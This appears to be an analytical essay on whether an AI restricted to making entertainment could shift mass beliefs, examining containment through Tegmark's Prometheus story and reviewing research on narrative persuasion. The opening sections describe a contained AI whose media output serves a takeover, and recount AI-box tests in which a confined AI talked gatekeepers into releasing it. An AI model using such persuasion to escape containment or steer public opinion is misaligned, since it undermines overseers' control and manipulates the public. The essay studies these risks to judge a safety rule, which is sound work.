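# How Much an AI Could Shift Mass Beliefs Through Entertainment Alone

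## What is the question, and how is a shift in belief measured?

An AI confined to entertainment is one whose operators let it affect the outside world only through novels, films, series or short videos, which people then choose to release to the public. It talks to nobody outside, writes no code that anyone runs and takes no action of its own. This rule appeals to people who worry about losing control of a powerful AI, since a film cannot copy itself onto a server. But stories sometimes reach hundreds of millions of people. The question is how far such an AI could shift a population's beliefs through stories alone. Whether the rule would make an AI safe depends in good part on the answer.

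### Tegmark's story

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who writes on cosmology and artificial intelligence, explored a version of this case in a story from his book *Life 3.0* (2017), reprinted in Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man* (2017). A secret group inside a technology company, the Omega team, builds an AI named Prometheus that is very good at programming AI systems and soon improves itself. The team fears that it will escape, so they keep it in a server room with no internet connection and let it send messages and documents only to a computer they control.

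They then need to make money from it. Small online jobs, such as transcribing audio, bring in about a million dollars a day, but the team can't earn much more that way without attracting notice. Computer games seem likely to earn far more, but a security specialist on the team objects that a game needs full access to the customer's hardware, that nobody on the team can fully understand the code Prometheus writes, and that the code might start spreading online. The same objection rules out most other software. The team therefore looks for products that are valuable, purely digital and easy for people to understand. They choose animated series because they think text and films "wouldn't pose a breakout risk".

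The specialist worries that a program could escape. The security assessment does not cover influence over viewers, although the team plans from the start to use the media company for a second purpose, taking over the world.

The story is a poor test of what entertainment can do by itself. Humans are in charge throughout. They buy the advertisements, hire the staff, set up the shell companies and choose the political goals. The series serve first to raise money, more than $100 million a day within three months, which pays for computer hardware, research and many other businesses. Most of the persuading comes later, through other channels. Within a year the team adds free news channels, which it runs at a loss to win trust and starts using for persuasion only about two years after the launch. It also offers online courses with what the Nautilus text calls "persuasion sequences", videos that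 each change a viewer's mind a little and make the viewer want the next one. Entertainment plays a part too, as blockbusters dramatise an accidental nuclear war and likeable characters from a rival nation begin to appear in popular shows. But the team also donates to politicians, pays bribes, creates jobs in poor regions and grooms candidates, so when country after country votes for its slogans, a reader can't tell how many of those votes were due to the films.

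### Output-only containment

Setting aside news channels, courses, money and the keepers' own ambitions, the scenario is a case of output-only containment, in which an AI is cut off from the world except for a limited kind of product that people choose to release. The nearest established idea is the "oracle AI", which *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes as a system that may only answer questions. The survey also recounts a well-known problem with confinement. In role-playing tests, a man playing the confined AI often persuaded his gatekeepers to release him, using only arguments.

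A rule that allows only entertainment narrows that route. A film can't respond to objections, and hardly anyone in its audience has access to the server room, though the people who approve each release do, and they have to watch it first. But entertainment also reaches a much larger audience. An oracle talks to a handful of people who know what it is and have reason to be wary, while a popular series reaches strangers watching for enjoyment.

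The definition leaves open what information the AI may receive from the world. Prometheus has a stored copy of much of the web, and it learns from reviews and ratings which films succeed with which audiences. If a system sees how the public received its last series before it writes the next one, the exchange resembles a very slow conversation, and a strict version of the rule would have to forbid that feedback too.

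### What could shift

"Moving mass belief" can mean at least three things. One is to move many people a little, such as raising support for a policy from 50% to 54%. Another is to move a few people a lot, where most viewers forget the series but one in a thousand reorganises their life around it. A third is to put an issue on the agenda, so that people think about it more and want their government to deal with it, even if nobody's opinion on the issue has changed.

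These outcomes need different evidence. Surveys of averages are good at detecting a shift across the whole population but can barely detect a large shift in a few people. If one adult in a thousand moves by two full standard deviations, an enormous change for a person, the population average moves by only 0.002 standard deviations, too little for any ordinary survey to detect. There is some reason to expect population-wide shifts more often. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2019) argues that everyone who receives persuasive information updates in the same direction and by about the same amount. But that claim is about information, and a story that most people merely enjoy might still change a few people's beliefs a great deal.

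In a trial reported in *A Radio Drama's Effects on HIV Attitudes and Policy Priorities*, Green, Groves and Manda (2021) interviewed Tanzanian villagers two weeks after they had heard a radio drama about HIV. The drama had moved HIV care higher on the villagers' agenda for the government.

A second set of distinctions concerns what changes in a person. If a film shows a nuclear war starting through a false alarm, a viewer may come to think that such an accident is likely. That is a belief, something the person takes to be true. The viewer may also come to favour taking missiles off high alert, which is an attitude, or to think that most other people favour it, which is a perceived norm. A perceived norm can change even if the viewer's own opinion does not. Behaviour is what the viewer then does, such as voting differently or joining a march. In everyday speech "belief" covers most of these,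 and the phrase "mass beliefs" uses the word in that loose sense, but one can change without the others. For example, a film might persuade millions that an accident is likely without increasing their support for any policy.

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) of 77 experimental comparisons involving radio, television and film. It sorts its findings in much the same way, but adds intentions (what people say they will do) and priorities (how important people think an issue is). It separates priorities from attitudes because a topic can become more important to people while their opinions about it stay the same. It also splits norms into what a person thinks others do and what a person thinks others approve of.

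### Three kinds of study

A randomised trial assigns people at random to see a film or not, so any later difference between the groups, beyond what luck would produce, comes from the film. A field experiment is a randomised trial in people's ordinary surroundings, where participants can ignore the message, talk through it or switch it off. A natural experiment uses differences in exposure that arose more or less by accident, such as which towns got a television signal first.

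*Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of evidence from advertising, politics, charity and finance, gives examples of the last two. A campaign for governor of Texas let researchers choose at random which media markets would get its advertisements early and which late. In a natural experiment, researchers compared American towns whose cable companies had added Fox News by 2000 with similar towns whose companies had not. Natural experiments can cover whole populations over years, which no trial of a single film does, but they assume that the early and late places were otherwise alike. American television did not spread at random in the 1950s, for example, so Gentzkow had to compare counties that looked similar and happened to get it at different times.

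### Effects in standard deviations

Studies ask their questions on different scales. One has viewers rate a minority group from 1 to 7, another counts right answers about a disease. To compare or pool them, researchers divide the difference between treated and untreated people by the usual spread of answers, the standard deviation (SD). *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* sets out several versions of this calculation, which differ mainly in whose spread goes into the denominator. Rahmani and colleagues use the spread in each study's control group, the people who did not get the story:

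effect in SD = (average of treated group − average of control group) / SD of control group

Across all their comparisons of a story against no message or an unrelated message, Rahmani and colleagues estimate an average effect of 0.236 standard deviations (SD). On a seven-point scale where the control group's answers have an SD of 1.5 points, that is a move of about a third of a point. For experiments in field settings alone, the estimate is 0.112 SD, with a margin of error that includes zero.

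Few people have a feel for a tenth of a standard deviation, so it helps to turn it into percentage points. Imagine that everyone has a leaning for or against some proposal, that these leanings follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve, and that a person says yes when the leaning passes a certain threshold. A film that pushes everybody by *d* standard deviations carries some of those just below the threshold over it. If *p* is the share who said yes before, and Φ is the function that gives the share of a normal curve lying below a given point, then

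new share = Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) + *d*)

When support starts at 50%, Φ⁻¹(0.50) is zero, so the new share is Φ(*d*). An effect of 0.112 SD raises support to about 54.5%, and 0.236 SD raises it to about 59.3%. *Learning loss due to school closures during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of pupils' test results, uses the same curve to convert points into SDs. Near the middle, one point equals about 0.025 SD.

The rule fails away from the middle, because fewer people stand close to the threshold when a view is rare.

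| Support before | Gain from 0.112 SD | Gain from 0.236 SD |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.5 points | 9.3 points |
| 20% | 3.3 points | 7.2 points |
| 10% | 2.1 points | 4.8 points |
| 5% | 1.3 points | 2.9 points |

So the figures for an evenly divided public are at or very near the maximum gain for an effect of a given size, and a fringe opinion gains much less. The conversion also assumes that everyone moves by the same amount. If a tenth of the audience instead moves by 2.36 SD and the rest not at all, the average effect is still 0.236 SD, but the gain at 50% support is only about 4.9 points, because most of that movement happens past the line, where it adds no supporters.

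### The persuasion rate

The second measure starts from people who change sides. DellaVigna and Gentzkow define the persuasion rate as the percentage who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and are not already persuaded. In their notation, T is the treated group and C the control group, *y* is the share of a group that behaves in the desired way, *e* is the share that received the message, and *y*0 is the share that would have behaved that way with no message at all:

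*f* = 100 × (*y*T − *y*C) / (*e*T − *e*C) × 1 / (1 − *y*0)

Suppose a broadcaster shows a drama in some towns and not in others. Half the people in the first group of towns watch it and nobody in the second group does, so exposure differs by 50 points. The share who take some action, such as getting vaccinated, is 33% in the first group and 30% in the second. Because only half the people in the first group watched, a 3-point difference across the group means a 6-point difference among viewers. Without the drama, 30% would have acted anyway, which leaves 70% who could still be persuaded. The persuasion rate is therefore 0.03 / 0.5 / 0.7, or about 8.6%.

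The two corrections can greatly change how large an effect appears. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine letters that raise election turnout by one percentage point. If only a tenth of the voters got a letter, and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 50%. The corrections also matter in their real cases, though less dramatically. Fox News added about 0.4 points to the Republican vote in the towns that got it, and NTV, an independent Russian channel, moved votes by 2.2 points in the 1999 parliamentary election, yet their persuasion rates are close, at 11.6% and 10.2%. Both are news channels, so these results are limited evidence about drama.

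For a whole population, the formula is more useful rearranged. The shift in points is the persuasion rate times the reach (the share of people who watch) times the share not yet persuaded. A high persuasion rate can therefore have a negligible effect on the public if few people watch. If the drama in the example were shown to a tenth of a country instead of half a town, it would move the national figure by 0.086 × 0.10 × 70, or 0.6 points.

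In simple cases, either measure can be converted into the other. If support starts at 50% and everyone in the treated group watches, gains of 4.5 and 9.3 percentage points correspond to persuasion rates of about 9% and 19%.

*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) defines the quantity researchers want to measure as the probability that a person acts with the message, given that the same person would not have acted without it. The usual formula for the persuasion rate equals this probability only under certain assumptions, one of which is that the message drives nobody away. If a film wins over five people and drives away two, the formula uses the net gain of three.

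A second assumption is that the people who watch are like the people who don't. In the example, 30% of the whole town would have got vaccinated anyway, but the share among viewers could be different. If it was half, then six of the other fifty in every hundred viewers changed their minds, a rate of 12%. If it was only a tenth, then six of the other ninety did, a rate of just under 7%. The later, published version of *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* finds that the usual measure often overstates the true rate.

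We also learn little from the example about people who could have watched but chose not to. Jun and Lee's bounds for this situation put the rate for the whole town between 4.3% and about 76%, because the half who didn't watch might have been impossible to persuade or very easy to persuade. Researchers can narrow that range by making everyone watch, as laboratory studies do, but then they are no longer studying entertainment as people ordinarily encounter it, by choosing what to watch.

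## How does a story change what people believe?

A film about a nuclear war started by a false alarm gives no evidence that false alarms are likely, and viewers know the events are invented. If they still leave more worried about accidental war, something other than argument has changed their minds. Psychologists have proposed several explanations: absorption in the plot, a lack of objections while watching, attachment to characters, and the example set by characters who do well or badly. These explanations overlap, and researchers have tested some much better than others.

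The explanation matters for estimating what a very skilled storyteller could do. If absorption causes persuasion, more absorbing stories should persuade more people. But better stories might only please audiences more, without changing their beliefs, if the most absorbed viewers are mainly those who already agreed.

### Absorption in the story

Most research on absorption goes back to Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*. They took the idea of narrative transportation from the psychologist Richard Gerrig, who compared a reader to a traveller who loses touch with some facts about home and returns slightly changed. They defined it as a state in which attention, mental imagery and feeling all focus on the events of the story. They thought this could change beliefs in three ways. Absorbed readers may raise fewer objections, they may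 treat the story almost like their own experience, and they may grow fond of the characters and give their views more weight.

To measure transportation, Green and Brock wrote a questionnaire that people fill in after reading a story. Readers rate each of its 15 statements from 1 to 7, so totals run from 15 to 105. Some statements are about feeling ("The narrative affected me emotionally"), some are about attention, such as whether the reader's mind wandered, and four are about how vividly the reader pictured particular characters or things.

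Green and Brock's main test story, "Murder at the Mall", comes from a bestselling book about how people die. In it, a psychiatric patient stabs a small girl to death in a shopping centre. A reader could easily conclude that malls are dangerous, that psychiatric patients need supervision and that the world is unjust, though the text doesn't argue for any of this. To check the questionnaire, Green and Brock also wrote a version in which the girl only giggles at a clown blowing bubbles. The average score was 74 for the murder version and 62 for the clown version.

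In three experiments with 440 students in all, they asked readers of the murder story about these beliefs and compared the more absorbed half with the less absorbed half. With the three experiments combined, the more absorbed half gave answers closer to the story on all four measures, but the differences were modest. In the largest experiment, the more absorbed readers scored 11.6 on a measure of how common they thought such violence was, and the others scored 10.8, a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations.

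Green and Brock also told some readers that the story was a newspaper report and others that it came from a fiction magazine. The label had no effect on absorption and no consistent effect on beliefs. Many students could not remember the label afterwards, which might explain the result, so in a fourth experiment participants had to circle "fiction" or "nonfiction" before they started reading. The label still made no difference. Knowing that a story is invented therefore seems to do little to stop it from changing readers' beliefs, at least when the story is realistic.

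### Does absorption cause the change?

Most of these studies rely on readers' own reports of how absorbed they were and don't vary absorption experimentally, so the link between absorption and belief could have other causes.

The link between absorption in a story, which researchers call transportation, and belief is well documented. In *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model*, a meta-analysis of 76 articles, van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues (2014) found that transportation correlates at 0.26 with beliefs that match the story, at 0.31 with intentions and at 0.44 with attitudes, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of 0.26 means that differences in absorption account for about 7% of the differences in belief. The figure for attitudes is harder to interpret, because van Laer and colleagues describe an attitude partly as how favourably people judge the story's plot,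 and people who were absorbed in a story would be expected to like it.

Readers' prior experiences and views are a likely confounder. For *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, Melanie Green gave 152 students a story about a gay man attending his college fraternity reunion. Students who were close to someone gay, or who knew fraternity life, became more absorbed. Many of them presumably had warmer views of gay men before reading the story. Similarly, people who have agreed to donate their organs get more absorbed than others in stories about organ donation.

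Prior sympathy with the story's message could produce almost exactly the pooled correlation between absorption and belief, even if absorption has no effect on belief. If sympathy correlates at 0.5 with absorption and at 0.5 with the beliefs people report afterwards, it will by itself make absorption and belief correlate at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Green and Brock ran a side study to test whether prior agreement explained the link between absorption and belief. They asked 50 students about their beliefs several weeks before the students read the murder story. Those earlier beliefs did not predict how absorbed the students became, but absorption did predict how far some beliefs changed. This suggests that prior agreement isn't the whole explanation, though a study of 50 people would usually miss a correlation of 0.2. People who are easily absorbed may also be easily persuaded for some other reason.

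A better test is to randomly assign readers to be more or less absorbed in a story and see whether their beliefs differ. Green and Brock found this difficult. In their second experiment, they told some students to immerse themselves in the story like an actor learning a role, and told others to look for words too hard for a fourth-grade reader, aged nine or ten. Neither absorption nor belief differed reliably between the groups. Some students who were told to look for hard words said they got caught up in the story and lost track of the task. The immersion instruction failed again in the third experiment.

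The fourth experiment used a milder story, "Two Were Left", about a boy and his dog who are starving on an ice floe and cannot bring themselves to kill each other. This time the readers who were hunting for words were less absorbed than those who read normally (59 against 64). They also agreed less with statements about loyalty and friendship that fit the story, averaging 4.65 against 4.86 on a seven-point scale, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation.

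That is evidence of causation, but looking for hard words also makes people take in less of a story. The word-hunters made more mistakes on a memory test, and once Green and Brock adjusted for those scores, the gap in beliefs was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.10). The gap remained significant when they measured comprehension differently. Students who read an unrelated story or none at all averaged 4.50. Compared with them, the word-hunters shifted about 40% as much as normal readers did (0.15 versus 0.36 points), although that smaller shift just missed significance. Perhaps a story can change the beliefs of people who are busy with something else.

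Later work found an even smaller role for absorption. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, pooled experiments that compared a story with a non-narrative message, such as a brochure. Immediately afterwards, stories were more persuasive by 0.14 SD. In the studies that measured transportation, it explained about 0.01 SD of the stories' advantage. That estimate is imprecise because it comes from few studies, but it doesn't support the idea that a story twice as absorbing would be twice as persuasive.

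### Fewer objections

The elaboration likelihood model, the dominant account of persuasion before this research, holds that lasting change comes from thinking hard about a message's arguments. People who dislike the message can use the same effort to argue back. In 2002, Michael Slater and Donna Rouner extended the model to stories, proposing that people who are following a plot and care about its characters do little counterarguing because it would distract them from the story and spoil their enjoyment. If Slater and Rouner are right, stories should have their greatest advantage with people who start out opposed, since they would otherwise raise the most objections.

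Counterarguing is hard to observe in readers of fiction. When Green and Brock asked students to list their thoughts about the murder story, they got reactions such as "Horrifying", which don't argue for or against anything. So in the second experiment they asked students to go back over the text and circle every "false note", meaning any passage that contradicted a fact or didn't make sense. The more absorbed half circled about 4 passages on average, and the less absorbed half more than 10. But the students did this after reading, so what they criticised when asked may differ from what they objected to while reading.

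Other studies have found similar results. Van Laer and colleagues found that people who were more transported by a story tended to have fewer critical thoughts, though the correlation (−0.20) was weaker than most of the others they measured. A 2020 meta-analysis by Ratcliff and Sun, described in Green and Appel's review *Narrative Transportation* (2024), found that stories provoke less resistance than non-narrative messages, whether resistance means counterarguing, anger or a feeling of being pushed.

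Krause and Rucker, whose experiments Green and Appel also review, found that people examine arguments less closely when they meet them inside a story. This helps weak arguments, but strong ones may persuade better as a plain statement of facts. If that holds generally, fiction is more useful to someone spreading a poorly supported belief than to someone with good evidence.

### Attachment to characters

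Emily Moyer-Gusé argued in 2008 that viewers become less resistant to persuasion when they identify with a character or form a parasocial relationship with one. Viewers who identify with a character forget themselves for a while and take on the character's goals and feelings, so they have little reason to argue with the character's point of view. In a parasocial relationship, viewers keep their own perspective but come to regard the character as a friend, and people trust their friends and do not expect a lecture from them.

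Friendships take time to form, so on this account a long series should persuade better than a single film. Most laboratory studies can't detect such a difference because they use one short text in a single sitting.

The evidence that stories change beliefs through attachment to characters is mixed. In Green and Brock's experiments, absorbed readers consistently thought better of the murdered girl, and usually of her older sibling. But this liking explained the link between absorption and belief for only one of the four belief measures. Other researchers have found more support for identification with characters, and a character's trustworthiness also seems to matter. In an experiment by Appel and Mara, described by Green and Appel, readers of a story about fuel-efficient driving were more inclined to drive that way if the character who spoke for it seemed trustworthy.

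### Learning from what happens to characters

The psychologist Albert Bandura argued that people learn by watching others, including fictional characters, and seeing whether they are rewarded or punished. Miguel Sabido, a Mexican producer, built telenovelas (serial melodramas) on this principle. In them, some characters behave well and prosper, while others behave badly and suffer. Transitional characters start with the audience's own doubts or bad habits and gradually change. Viewers can recognise themselves in a transitional character, and when he succeeds, they may come to believe that they can change too.

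Huang and Green tested whether a transitional character makes a story more persuasive, using stories about COVID-19 vaccination for African American readers. Green and Appel report that a narrator who was sceptical at first and later accepted the vaccine persuaded readers better than one who was more positive from the start. This fits Bandura's theory, but a narrator who changes their mind also voices the audience's doubts and shows why they might be mistaken, which would help in an ordinary argument too.

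A character's example can influence viewers even when nobody means to teach them anything. Dal Cin and colleagues showed smokers a film whose main character smokes, and afterwards the smokers associated smoking more strongly with themselves on a test of automatic associations. Trials of whole dramas are weaker evidence about role models, because a drama that changes behaviour usually also has an absorbing plot, likeable characters and plain information.

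### False facts from fiction

Stories also contain incidental claims about the real world, and readers pick these up even when they are false. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, gave 58 people in Cologne a 19-page story called "The Kidnapping", in which a student's family and friends stage a mock abduction. The characters make 16 claims about the world, and each reader got eight in a true form and eight in a false one. One false claim was that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. A second version of the story swapped the true and false claims, so that neither set was easier to believe. Another 23 people read an unrelated story and served as the baseline.

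Half of the participants rated their agreement with the 16 claims on a nine-point scale right after reading, and the other half did so two weeks later. True claims in the story had almost no effect, presumably because people already believed them. False claims lowered belief in the truth by 0.34 points right after reading and by 0.61 points after two weeks. Appel and Richter call this a sleeper effect, meaning persuasion that grows after the message has ended. They suggest that readers discount a story's claims at first because they know fiction is unreliable, but later remember the claims and forget where they came from.

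This result is weaker than it looks. Different people answered at the two times, 29 in each group. The growth of 0.27 points is only about one and a half times its standard error, so chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in seven. The test that Appel and Richter found significant compares false claims with true ones, and that difference widened partly because belief in the true claims rose by 0.15 points. They also report no results on absorption or on memory for the source, and they acknowledge that the study cannot show which process was at work. The averages also don't show whether anyone changed sides, since most readers may just have agreed with the truth a little less strongly.

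Forgetting the source may not be the right explanation either. PsyPost's *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* describes experiments in which sensational headlines made people doubt an article at first, but belief recovered two weeks later, even among people whom the researchers reminded of the headline. The experiments used news headlines, so the same test with fiction would be more informative.

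Several studies have found that people learn false facts from fiction. In work by Marsh and Fazio, which Green and Appel review, readers of a story that put Russia's capital in St Petersburg repeated such errors in a later quiz, even after a warning that the text might contain mistakes. Absorption in the story, known as transportation, does not seem to cause this learning. Fazio and colleagues found no relation between the two, and their participants made more errors after reading the false facts in a list than in a story. Readers may therefore pick up a false claim in dialogue through ordinary memory, whereas the lesson of a plot depends more on involvement with events.

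### How long the effect lasts

If stories regularly had sleeper effects, their lead over other messages should grow with time. Under the elaboration likelihood model, it should shrink, because people absorbed in a story don't think hard about its arguments, and changes made with little thought tend to fade. Oschatz and Marker tried to settle this with 14 studies that measured people immediately and again one day to six months later.

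| Story's advantage over a non-narrative message | Immediately | Later |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.14 SD | 0.16 SD |
| Beliefs | 0.02 SD | 0.11 SD |
| Attitudes | 0.17 SD | 0.19 SD |
| Intentions | 0.16 SD | 0.13 SD |
| Behaviour | not measured | 0.15 SD |

The overall advantage barely changed, and the difference between 0.14 and 0.16 is well within the margin of error. For beliefs, the margins of error for both estimates include zero. For fiction alone, the later advantage was 0.08 SD, with a margin of error that just includes zero. Absorption during reading did not explain the later advantage.

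A story's lead over a brochure can look constant while the effects of both fade. If both lose half their effect at a similar pace, the difference between them shrinks only a little in absolute terms, and 14 studies could easily miss the change. Oschatz and Marker interpret their result as both kinds of message wearing off together.

Their own figures also show a sign of decline. Across studies, the lead was 0.002 SD smaller for each extra day of delay. They regard this as close to zero, but over the average delay of 62 days it adds up to about 0.12 SD, which is most of the lead. Because the studies used different stories, this is weak evidence of fading and even weaker evidence of growth. Nearly all the studies were also about health. For a forecast of mass persuasion, it seems safer to assume that the effect of a single story fades than that it grows.

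### When stories fail

van Laer and colleagues suggested that absorption suffers when audiences notice that somebody is trying to sell them something. They offered this as a proposition for others to test, and the results since then have been mixed. Green and Appel describe experiments in which a warning about persuasive intent made people less absorbed and more inclined to find a story corny, and corniness itself reduced the story's effect. On the other hand, Ratcliff and Sun found that stories meet less resistance than other messages even when their purpose is obvious. A second meta-analysis by van Laer and colleagues, from 2019, even found that transportation has stronger effects in commercial stories than in others. Opinions about products may simply be easier to move than a smoking habit.

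Audiences thus appear to forgive a visible motive more readily than clumsy writing. Learning about the motive afterwards may do little to reduce the story's influence. After readers had finished a story, Green and Donahue told them that its author had deliberately deceived them. The readers thought badly of the author, but their attitudes still moved towards the story's view.

Some messages fail because they aren't part of the plot. Dahlstrom found that people are more likely to accept a claim when it changes what happens next in the story than when a character merely mentions it, and the difference was still there two weeks later. Advertisers' stories also work better when the product solves a problem in the plot than when it has little to do with the events.

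Some stories backfire. Andreeva and Green wrote stories whose main characters respond kindly to their own mistakes, hoping that readers would become kinder to themselves. None of their three studies found this effect, and in one, the more absorbed readers ended up with less self-compassion. The researchers suspect that the stories reminded readers of painful failures before they had time to take in the lesson. Follow-up studies have found improvement after two weeks. Appel reported a different reversal, in which readers who felt unlike a character then behaved in the opposite way.

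An author also can't control which character the audience sides with. J. Cohen and colleagues gave people a story in which two characters disagree about demonstrations on an Israeli campus over the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Readers who identified with the character they had disagreed with became more moderate, while those who identified with the character who already shared their view became more extreme. A writer who tries to win over sceptical viewers by including a sympathetic character who shares their view therefore risks making them more extreme.

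## What do randomised trials of dramas and films find?

Much of the evidence on how stories persuade comes from students reading short texts. Someone trying to persuade a whole country would use films, serials and radio dramas. Researchers have tested these too, sometimes on thousands of people in their own villages. Audiences usually shift modestly towards a story's message, and the shift seems to be smaller outside the laboratory. It also tends to be limited to views closely related to what the story showed.

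### The average effect

The broadest summary is the meta-analysis by Rahmani and colleagues, which draws on 377 findings and about 24,000 participants in 12 countries. The stories range from radio serials about HIV to *The Hunger Games*, *The X-Files* and a *30 Rock* episode about climate change. In 63 of the 77 comparisons, the control group got no message or an unrelated one. The average of 0.236 SD given earlier comes from those 63, and the table breaks it down by outcome. The 95% interval is roughly the range of true averages that would fit the data.

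| Outcome | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.236 SD | 0.139 to 0.332 |
| Beliefs | 0.316 SD | 0.082 to 0.550 |
| Intentions | 0.299 SD | 0.114 to 0.484 |
| Attitudes | 0.276 SD | 0.149 to 0.404 |
| Behaviour | 0.210 SD | 0.008 to 0.411 |
| Priorities | 0.163 SD | −0.129 to 0.455 |
| Perceived norms | 0.058 SD | −0.185 to 0.301 |

The intervals for the effects on beliefs, intentions, attitudes and behaviour are all above zero, though the one for behaviour only just is. They overlap so much that the outcomes can't be ranked with much confidence. Only four studies measured priorities and eight measured perceived norms, too few to tell a small effect from none.

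Dramas and films can change behaviour as well as survey answers. In one Indian trial that Rahmani and colleagues include, researchers showed a film promoting iron-fortified salt in 64 of 200 villages, and use of the salt rose by 5.5 percentage points. But few experiments show a story changing people's broad values. Attitudes usually change only on the issue the story deals with.

One coding rule probably raises the average. When it was unclear which way a story should move people, Rahmani and colleagues recorded the size of the effect and ignored its direction, so chance differences in opposite directions couldn't cancel out. If a film has no effect and its trial has a standard error of 0.2 SD, the recorded effect will average about 0.16 SD. This problem is most likely to arise with ordinary films and shows, which often have no stated message.

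Publication bias could also inflate the average. If journals prefer successful studies, small studies will tend to be published only when their effects are large, so published small studies will show larger effects than big ones. Rahmani and colleagues looked for this pattern across all 377 findings and found almost no relation between a study's precision and its effect (p = 0.83). They also searched for unpublished dissertations. These checks are somewhat reassuring, but the test mixes laboratory and field trials, which differ in much more than size.

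A second review, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of Entertainment-Education interventions* (Doré, Rebitschek and colleagues, 2025), covers only health. It pooled 39 controlled studies and found an average effect of 0.28 SD, with 0.18 SD for attitudes and 0.16 SD for behaviour. The 0.28 SD average excludes one outlier. Including it lowers the average to 0.15 SD, with an interval that includes zero. One study among 39 would need an effect of roughly minus 4 or 5 SD to lower the average that much, which is hard to believe of any film or drama, so excluding it seems reasonable.

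The choice of control group matters more. Doré and colleagues found an average effect of 0.60 SD when the control group got nothing and 0.19 SD when it got other material. People who watch any health video may think more about their health afterwards and may guess that the researchers hope for an improvement, so the lower figure is closer to the effect of the story itself.

Unlike Rahmani and colleagues, Doré and colleagues found signs of publication bias, but the signs are hard to interpret. When failed studies go unpublished, too many of the remaining small studies usually lie above the average, but here more studies lie below it. Results also varied so much between studies that no single average describes health dramas well.

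Rahmani and colleagues' search ended in 2020, and 73% of the papers they found came from the United States. Their average is therefore a fair summary of what researchers had tested by then, but it doesn't show how a hit series would do in countries such as Brazil or Indonesia. They also didn't register their analysis in advance.

### Laboratory and field

The comparison between settings matters most for predicting what a released film would do. The average effect is 0.322 SD in the laboratory (interval 0.188 to 0.455), 0.276 SD online (−0.018 to 0.570) and 0.112 SD in the field (−0.080 to 0.303). If half the public already holds a view, the laboratory average corresponds to a gain of about 12.6 percentage points among viewers, compared with the 4.5 points calculated earlier from the field average.

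Laboratory experiments inflate results in several ways. Participants watch the whole film, even if they would never have chosen it, and they don't cook or chat while it plays. Researchers usually question them within minutes, while the story is fresh. Because the same researchers showed the film, participants can often guess which answers would please them. In ordinary life, viewers also hear other opinions before anyone asks for theirs.

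The field trials used different stories on different topics, so the gap between 0.322 and 0.112 isn't a clean measure of this inflation. Rahmani and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Wilke and others, in which the same story had stronger effects in a laboratory-like setting than in the field.

The field average is uncertain, and its true value could be zero or close to the laboratory figure. The interval extends about 3.3 standard errors on either side of the estimate, rather than the usual 2, which suggests that a few trials carry most of the weight.

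Field trials don't always test ordinary viewing, either. In one study that Rahmani and colleagues count as a field trial, 48 American students watched either an episode of a show about diversity in science or nothing. In several of the African trials, researchers invited people to a screening or a listening session. Someone half-watching at home might respond less than these audiences did.

### Made to teach or made to entertain

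Entertainment-education is drama made to change its audience as well as to amuse it, an aim that film studios usually don't have. Rahmani and colleagues found almost no difference in persuasive effect, with an average of 0.233 SD for stories made to teach and 0.241 SD for stories made to entertain. A rule that let an AI make entertainment but banned educational messages might therefore remove very little of its influence.

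The comparison is flawed because researchers tested the educational dramas more often in the field and the commercial ones more often in the laboratory. If laboratory studies inflate results, the equal averages may hide an advantage for stories designed to persuade. Ignoring the direction of effects may also have raised the average for commercial films more. Rahmani and colleagues recommend a fair test that shows similar audiences both kinds of programme on the same subject.

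Stories were not clearly more persuasive than plain messages with the same content. Across 14 comparisons, stories had an average advantage of 0.231 SD, with an interval from −0.133 to 0.595. Much of this apparent advantage comes from attitudes, where the estimate is large (0.444 SD) but extremely imprecise. The estimate for beliefs is 0.008 SD. These results fit the modest advantage that Oschatz and Marker found for stories in general.

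If stories are not much better at persuading than plain messages, their main strength may be that people want to watch them. Participants in several trials enjoyed the story more than the factual version. But none of the trials that compared stories with plain messages let people choose whether to watch, so those trials don't measure how many more people a story would attract.

### A drama after genocide

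Individual field trials show more clearly than averages which answers change. One of the first took place in Rwanda, where radio had helped to incite the genocide of 1994. Ten years later, a radio soap opera called *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn") aimed to promote reconciliation. In the story, two communities turn violent after a land shortage and government favouritism, and a young couple from opposite sides start a youth movement for peace.

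*Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (Paluck, 2009) tested the drama in 12 communities matched in pairs. In each pair, one community chosen at random heard the reconciliation drama and the other heard a soap opera about health. Forty adults in each community met once a month for a year and listened to four 20-minute episodes each time.

The drama taught lessons about how mass violence develops and how people recover from trauma. After a year, its listeners were no more likely than the control group to believe these lessons, and they were less likely to believe one of them, that traumatised people can recover. Paluck suggests that people resist messages about things they have lived through. For example, the drama taught that violence builds up slowly, but many listeners remembered the killing as sudden.

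The drama did change listeners' answers about how people should behave. Someone with a 50% chance of advising their children to marry within their own group would have had about a 40% chance after hearing the drama. Listeners were also more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree.

People in the reconciliation communities also voiced more dissent when they had a real decision to make. At the end of the study, each community received a stereo and had to decide who would look after it. The researchers recorded a total of seven dissenting opinions in the six reconciliation communities, compared with one in the six health communities.

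Paluck concludes that the drama changed perceived norms and behaviour but not personal beliefs. The evidence on behaviour is more convincing, because participants thought it was off the record. The questions about norms are less clear. One, on whether people should keep quiet when they disagree, arguably measures personal attitudes. Answers to the only question that asked directly about other people, whether there was mistrust in the community, didn't change. Because the study had only 12 communities, one or two unusual ones could have affected the results a good deal.

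### Reporting violence in Uganda

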